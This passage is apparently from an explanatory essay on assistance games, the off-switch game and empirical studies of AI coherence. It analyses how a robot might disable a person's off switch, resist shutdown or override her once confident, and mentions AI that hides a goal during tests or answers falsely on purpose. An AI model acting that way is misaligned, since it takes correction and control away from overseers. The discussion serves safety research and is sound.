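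The robot needs a model of the person here too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if her goal had been different. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for solving complex assistance games, and the method also requires a model that predicts how people respond to the AI.

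*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game. Suppose a robot is considering booking Priya a holiday that she can't cancel. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the holiday is worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. It can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the holiday and let her switch it off if she objects.

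Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Priya never errs, she accepts a good holiday and stops a bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e:

| Priya's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of booking at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
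| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

So the robot should defer only if her error rate is below 40 percent, which is also the chance that its own best guess is wrong. The same rule applies at other levels of confidence, so if the robot is 99 percent sure the holiday is good, it gains by deferring only if Priya errs less than 1 percent of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports a similar, almost linear trade-off in games with several agents, between an agent's uncertainty and its belief that the human is irrational.

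Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They also studied a noisily rational person. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random, as lightning might. The first is what it gains because she doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

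Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. Some robots also shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from such cases. If Priya's choices earn her 6 by her own standards and the robot's would earn her 10, a robot that only maximizes her score has a reason to take control away from her.

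### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Its example is an AI that considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts working towards the first, sees that its programmers are about to switch it off, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 4 whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less skilfully than it could and score 6, so shutting down looks better than compromising. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until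 it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal and score 10.

An AI has a reason to defer to people only if it expects their behaviour to track the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Designing the AI to think it can't learn the goal by observation would therefore remove its reason to defer. This means that two of the argument's idealizations conflict. A learner has more reason to defer to a person the more reliably her choices reveal what she wants, but a better learner extracts that information sooner and then no longer needs to defer.

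In Priya's case, this can happen after a single statement. Suppose she errs 10 percent of the time and tells the robot that the holiday sounds good. The robot's confidence rises from 60 to 93 percent, which makes its guess more reliable than her next verdict. If she then changed her mind and the robot treated her new verdict as independent evidence, its confidence would fall back to 60 percent, and booking would still have a positive expected value.

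The robot may also have a reason to resist before it has learned anything. Suppose it could remove her veto, read her messages to find out for certain whether she would like the holiday, and book only if she would. This is worth 6 minus whatever is lost by reading the messages, while deferring is worth 5. If that loss is less than 1, the robot removes her veto while it is still only 60 percent sure she would like the holiday. Arbital makes the same point about advanced AI in general, which may foresee what it will eventually conclude and act accordingly now.

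It is contradictory to expect an ideal learner to defer to a person forever for the sake of information if it has already learned everything she can teach it. The argument is consistent if it concerns an AI that is still learning and has no easier way to learn, but then it holds only for a time. That time could be long if the person keeps acquiring information the AI can't get elsewhere, such as how her back feels each morning.

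Assuming a perfect human doesn't extend the argument for deference much. A fully informed robot would lose nothing by deferring to someone who never errs, but it would gain nothing either. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that if communication has any cost, a robot with no uncertainty will always bypass human supervision, even when the human is fully rational.

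### Whether losing deference matters

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI which has correctly learned what we want doesn't need to defer, just as good parents don't need to obey a toddler who angrily tells them to go away forever. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise finds that neither accepting correction nor benefiting people logically requires the other.

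Arbital accepts part of this reply. If we knew how to specify a starting state of uncertainty from which an AI would reliably learn our true values, we could let it learn and wouldn't need the off switch. The worry is that we will specify that starting state wrongly.

Suppose a robot assumes that Priya is noisily rational and has no bias towards the present. After watching her choose dinner on a thousand evenings, it is certain that she is better off with takeaways. She then tells it to stop ordering them. Its model implies that she chooses cooking by mistake one evening in ten, so it may treat her instruction as another mistake. More data has only made it more confident in the wrong answer. People most need an off switch when the AI's model of them is wrong, and the argument from uncertainty offers no guarantee in that case.

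### Whether people have a utility function to learn

Assistance games also assume that the person has a utility function for the robot to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. A robot that considers only utility functions can't represent the possibility that she has none, however cautious it is about which one she has.

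In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that a single scale can't represent values that a person has no common measure for. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so an AI could satisfy a cruel preference and still meet the theory's standard. They propose aligning an AI with norms that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

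This proposal reduces the need to infer goals from behaviour, because people can state and debate norms openly, but it doesn't remove that need. For example, an assistant that has to respect its user's privacy must still work out what she would regard as private, and her habits may be a poor guide.

### Noisy choices and incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but relax the ideal person. She sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, and a random error affects how good each option seems to her. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, she picks the better option 76 percent of the time when it is better by 1, and 98 percent of the time when it is better by 3. The robot estimates her utilities from these choices and decides whether to defer:

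| | Robot is certain of her utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is highest |

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred. Three methods of representing uncertainty, from a crude approximation to a much more accurate one, led to broadly similar decisions. So a robot doesn't have to be an ideal Bayesian for the argument to apply, but it must track its uncertainty.

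Benavoli and colleagues then drop completeness, the assumption that a person can always compare two options. A shop clerk, for example, may care about both pleasing customers and following the refund policy, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she has to choose, she may grant a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she ranks options on a single scale will treat this as error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her select both options when she can't compare them, and to have the robot learn several scales.

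For shutdown itself, they propose giving the instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on any other task can justify disobeying it. This breaks the continuity axiom, but it doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty, so it doesn't weaken as the robot learns. However, the robot would also obey a mistaken instruction, so designers have to decide carefully who may order a shutdown.

### Several misaligned advisers

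*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes the assumption that the AI is ideal. Suppose a doctor consults three AI systems, each built by the maker of a different drug. Each system aims for good treatment for her patients but adds 0.3 to the value of its maker's drug. Averaged over the three systems, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

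Collina and colleagues prove that competition between AI systems can serve a user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned system when some weighted combination of the competing systems' utilities comes close to hers. One version of the result allows the user to be only noisily rational, but it requires that a perfectly aligned system could have told her roughly how good each option was.

The condition fails if the systems share a bias. If all three makers would rather sell a drug than recommend exercise, no weighted average removes that preference. The result also allows the doctor to choose imperfectly but still assumes that she has a single utility function, which means her values fit on one scale.

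### Predicting an AI from its behaviour

People face the same problem in reverse when they try to predict an AI's actions from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that observers can see how well the AI's decisions turn out, that the AI knows the effects of its actions in familiar settings, and that it always picks what it believes is best. Even under these assumptions, its behaviour in familiar settings may not determine what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

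In their example, a medical AI chooses between an old and a new treatment. Forty percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. The new treatment works for all of them and the old one for half, so this group contributes 0.2 to the new treatment's overall advantage in success rate. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them this blood pressure. For the 60 percent who wouldn't otherwise have had it, the AI might believe anything from "the new treatment always works and the old one never does" to the reverse. Its estimate of the overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

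Observers can better predict the AI's choices in familiar settings. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had this blood pressure, and the new treatment's success rate among them was 0.5 higher than the old one's. That group would add 0.45 to the new treatment's overall advantage. The remaining 10 percent could change the total by at most 0.1 either way, so the AI would have to favour the new treatment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can rule out a decision in this way. The condition assumes the AI chooses optimally by its own standards. If it makes systematic errors, observers need to model those errors too.

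## Measurements of how consistent AI systems are

Bellot and colleagues assumed that an AI always picks what it believes is best. Since 2023, researchers have tried several methods of testing how closely real systems fit assumptions like this. Some found that AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, while others found that their mistakes sometimes become less consistent.

### The 2023 survey

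In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue a single goal. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, and Sohl-Dickstein expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex. According to the "hot mess theory", more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

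Fifteen people took part in a survey to test whether more intelligent entities are less coherent. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Nobody was told the hypothesis. In every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein took this as a sign that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal was unlikely.

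The survey records the opinions of eleven people, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does well on both measures. A large company whose departments never work against each other may do well only on the second, because it may have too many aims for a simple description.

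The choice of entries may also have produced part of the pattern. An institution can become famous because its staff are brilliant or because it is well organized. A famous institution that is badly organized probably has brilliant staff, so the two qualities can look inversely related among famous institutions even if they are unrelated among institutions in general.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

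Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the errors of AI systems. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between runs. In summer 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. They also trained small models on a toy problem.

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as error |
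|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (GPQA and MMLU) | Answer questions on science and general knowledge | Too little probability on the right answer |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Fix 500 reported problems in real software | Failed tests |
| Safety questions | Answer questions about, for example, being disconnected | Answers that differ from the desired one |
| Toy optimization | Move step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface | Ending too high on the surface |

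A model attempted each question or coding problem about 30 times. In all four settings, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more steps.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question or coding problem into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

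Raising a model's reasoning budget, the setting that controls how long it may think, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. So the finding is that a model's errors tend to be more erratic when it happens to take longer than usual over a question, not that giving it more time makes them erratic.

Averaging several answers also reduces error-incoherence. Suppose a model's error consists of 0.10 bias and 0.30 variance, so its error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls to 23 percent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. Averaging is hard to use when an AI acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a company's database can't be averaged with other runs in which the AI didn't take it.

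### Larger models

Model size had a less uniform effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Accuracy improved with size in all three families, so the rise concerns only the make-up of the remaining errors.

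The result was clearer on the toy problem, in which Hägele and colleagues trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves downhill in small steps. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and the resulting error could eventually make up most of the total as other errors shrink.

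### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objected that the paper's original version used "incoherence" for a narrow technical quantity and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 on the measure, although it hardly ever makes an error. RobertM also thought the results on model size mostly went against the paper's conclusion. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

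One of the researchers accepted the point about the word and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in an earlier abstract and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In their revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post but defended the paper. He replied that error-incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three settings where the researchers had compared them. Those two were the 2023 survey and the toy problem. The third setting, the only one that uses working language models, gave mixed results. The evidence about size is therefore weak, and Sohl-Dickstein considers the result about task length much more robust.

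The result about length is less obvious than some readers thought, at least for coding. They expected it because models make more random mistakes on harder tasks. But if a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence on that test is *p*, which falls as the model fails more often. Error-incoherence can be higher on longer tasks only if the failures are mostly on tests that the model sometimes passes, not on tests that it always fails.

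The same formula can give erratic behaviour a perfect score for consistency. A model that writes a different useless program on every run fails the test every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. Optimal behaviour can also look inconsistent, as a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out. In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random wins half the rounds, and no strategy can guarantee more. If we count every lost round as an error, this ideal player has an error-incoherence of one half.

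*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between short and long attempts at the same question. A short argument may make only one or two of the four possible answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. This explanation also fits the data. It doesn't undermine the forecast that errors on long tasks will vary, but it weakens the claim that the models become less coherent as they think.

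RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein said that an AI with a hidden goal would produce consistent errors, which the measure counts as bias. RobertM replied to another commenter that such an AI would look friendly, and perhaps incoherent, while researchers were measuring it. RobertM is right about tests that the AI recognizes, because an AI that behaved well throughout the test would show only its unintentional mistakes, which could easily be random.

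The commenter whom RobertM was answering saw a link between variance and alignment. If AI systems learned to be competent before they learned the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system can identify the action that serves its goal and has little reason to vary it. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that order of learning. But the commenter called the paper only "extremely weak evidence" that advanced AI will tend to fail through confusion rather than scheming, which seems fair.

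### Fitting a utility scale to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025) appeared a year before these exchanges and seems to point the other way. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models choices across many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. It fitted more capable models better, and they concluded that these models form increasingly coherent values.

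A scale can fit choices that vary from run to run. Suppose a model picks A over B on 73 percent of runs and B over C on 73 percent. The formula for noisy choices, with β set to 1, then places A one unit above B and B one unit above C, which predicts that the model will pick A over C on 88 percent of runs. If it does, its choices are noisy but consistent with one scale, but if it picks C more often than A, no scale fits all three results.

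A good fit to a scale that gives each option one score is informative because such a scale could easily fail to fit. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so the scale has to account for 4,950 comparisons with only a hundred numbers. Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but that result doesn't make a good fit meaningless, because Shah's function assigns a separate value to every action in every history.

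A test of this kind can miss gaps in preferences if it offers only two answers. A model with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album still has to name one. If it names each half the time, the scale gives them equal scores, and the gap looks like indifference. A researcher could detect the gap by adding a dollar to the egg. If the model still chose evenly between the album and the egg with the dollar, but always preferred the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, no single scale would fit its choices. Thornley's objection to the argument from exploitation depends on such cases, so a good average fit doesn't rebut it unless the test includes them.

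A model's answers can also vary between runs. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected and got a different answer almost every time. They chose the question because its answers varied unusually widely, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single reply may be a poor guide to a model's attitude to shutdown. In open-ended versions of the safety questions, answers also tended to vary more when the models reasoned for longer.

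*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) reviews other research which found that language models violate principles of decision theory and show biases like those of people. A utility scale can still fit a model's choices well on average. A model's answers could match the scale's predictions in 95 percent of comparisons and contradict each other in the rest, perhaps in the cases a psychologist would choose to test.

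Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether models have values that shape their decisions or only parrot opinions. Consistency alone can't settle this, since an actor playing a miser can answer questions about money consistently and still be generous. A better test would compare a model's answers with what it does as an agent, when it has a task to finish and its choices involve trade-offs. Grace's argument about incentives would lead us to expect consistency to rise with capability, but better imitation of consistent people could produce the same pattern.

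### Irrational reasoning and misaligned values

Qian and He try to separate two reasons a model might give a poor answer. It may have the wrong values, or it may have the right values but fail to find the answer that serves them. They call the loss from the second problem "rational value risk" and define it as the average utility of a rational reasoner's answers minus the average utility of the model's own.

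For mathematics and coding, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the rational reasoner is assumed to be always correct, so the risk is just the model's error rate. On problems from two 2025 mathematics contests, the error rate was 0.885 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.510 for GPT-5.2, 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.414 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The margins of error for the last three are about 0.1, so their order means little. These figures describe particular models and settings in the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

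Qian and He also followed a small open model, Tülu-3-8B, through three stages of training. It learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from answers that a program could check. Its error rates after each stage were as follows:

| Test | Examples | Comparisons | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
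| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| 2025 contest problems | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

They conclude that aligning a model's values reduces irrationality but doesn't eliminate it. Training did help on the easier tests, but hardly at all on the contest problems. But a small model that can't solve a contest problem isn't clearly irrational, any more than a schoolchild who can't solve it is. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, the model's rationality would depend on whether another program on the same machine could have done better.

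The error rate also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. A model that could solve a problem but deliberately gave a false answer would score the same as one that tried and failed. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this difficulty in inferring people's goals, since pursuing a bad goal well can produce the same behaviour as pursuing a good goal badly. Qian and He's definition separates irrationality from misaligned values by taking the utility function as given, but their data can't be used to tell the two apart.

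Conversation has no answer key, so Qian and He used the replies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of the rational reasoner's. The size of the gap depended on the judge. On one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-72B fell short of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.079 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, the gap was −0.002, meaning that it rated its own replies about as highly as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers. A stronger model is also only a stand-in for a perfectly rational one, so the gap between two real models doesn't show how far either is from the ideal.

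Longer reasoning reduced the error rate in these tests, with diminishing returns. On school mathematics, Tülu-3-8B got 86 percent of problems wrong with no tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, 15 percent with 256 and 12 percent with 2,048. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because they measured the make-up of the errors rather than their number. Taking a majority vote also helped, much as averaging did in their experiment. On harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 45 percent with two votes to 21 percent with 32.

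### Rationality in a changed environment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply a similar measure to agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, they subtract the true value of the agent's action from that of the best available action, then add up these losses. If the best action is worth 10 and the agent takes one worth 7, the loss is 3.

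They then explain why an agent might lose more after training than during it. Part of the difference comes from changes in the environment, as when a robot that learned to walk on a dry floor meets a wet one. The rest comes from how well the learning method generalizes from limited experience. They prove an upper bound for each part. In experiments with two simple simulated worlds, one about driving a taxi and the other about walking near a cliff, changes in the environment made the agents' choices worse. Training in varied environments and standard techniques for keeping a learned model simple both improved the agents' choices.

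Qian and colleagues judge choices by their true values, whatever the agent had reason to believe. Suppose the chance of rain is really 36 percent, but a walker has good evidence that it is 60 percent. She takes her umbrella, which is worth 5 on the scores from the umbrella example, although leaving it is worth 6.4. The measure records a loss of 1.4, even though her choice is rational under expected utility theory. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this difference and prefer the objective standard because it is hard to look inside a trained system. That standard is reasonable for predicting how an agent will perform, but a large loss may reflect bad information rather than bad reasoning.

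### Why the measurements can disagree

A system can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. Consider a chess program that varies its openings, a robot that only twitches, and a chatbot that always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea:

| | Behaves the same on every run | Choices fit one scale for the options | Pursues a goal in varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
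| Chess program | No | Yes, if it varies only between equally good openings | Yes, within chess |
| Twitching robot | Yes | It makes no choices to fit | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | No | No |

Hägele and colleagues measured how errors vary between runs, and Mazeika and colleagues measured how well choices fit one scale. Neither study tested whether an agent kept working towards the same end over weeks of different tasks. That kind of consistency matters most to the claim that a capable AI will pursue a misaligned goal.

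The two studies also examined different parts of a model's behaviour, so both could be right about the same models. Suppose a model gives the answer its scale predicts 99 times in 100 and errs at random once. The scale fits the model very well, but nearly all of the model's error is variance. If a more capable successor erred at random once in 1,000 times, the scale would fit better and the error would be just as random.

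### Poor fit and contradiction

Data can show how well an idealization fits real systems, but not that it is contradictory. Even if every language model ever tested had circular preferences, an agent with coherent preferences would still be possible, since a short program that ranks three drinks has them. Showing that no agent could fit a description requires deriving a contradiction from it, as in the proof that no program is logically omniscient. A perfect test score would not overturn that proof, because a model that judged a million sentences of arithmetic correctly would still be wrong or uncertain about others.

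Measurements of consistency are useful for telling harmless idealizations from misleading ones. Suppose an argument depends on an AI agent pursuing one goal throughout a month's work. Researchers could give agents tasks that last a day, a week and a month, interrupt them at random, and record how often they return to the same goal. If they returned 99 percent of the time, assuming perfect persistence might do little harm. If they returned only 50 percent of the time on the longest tasks, anyone making the argument would have to explain how a plan could continue when the agent drops it after half of the interruptions.
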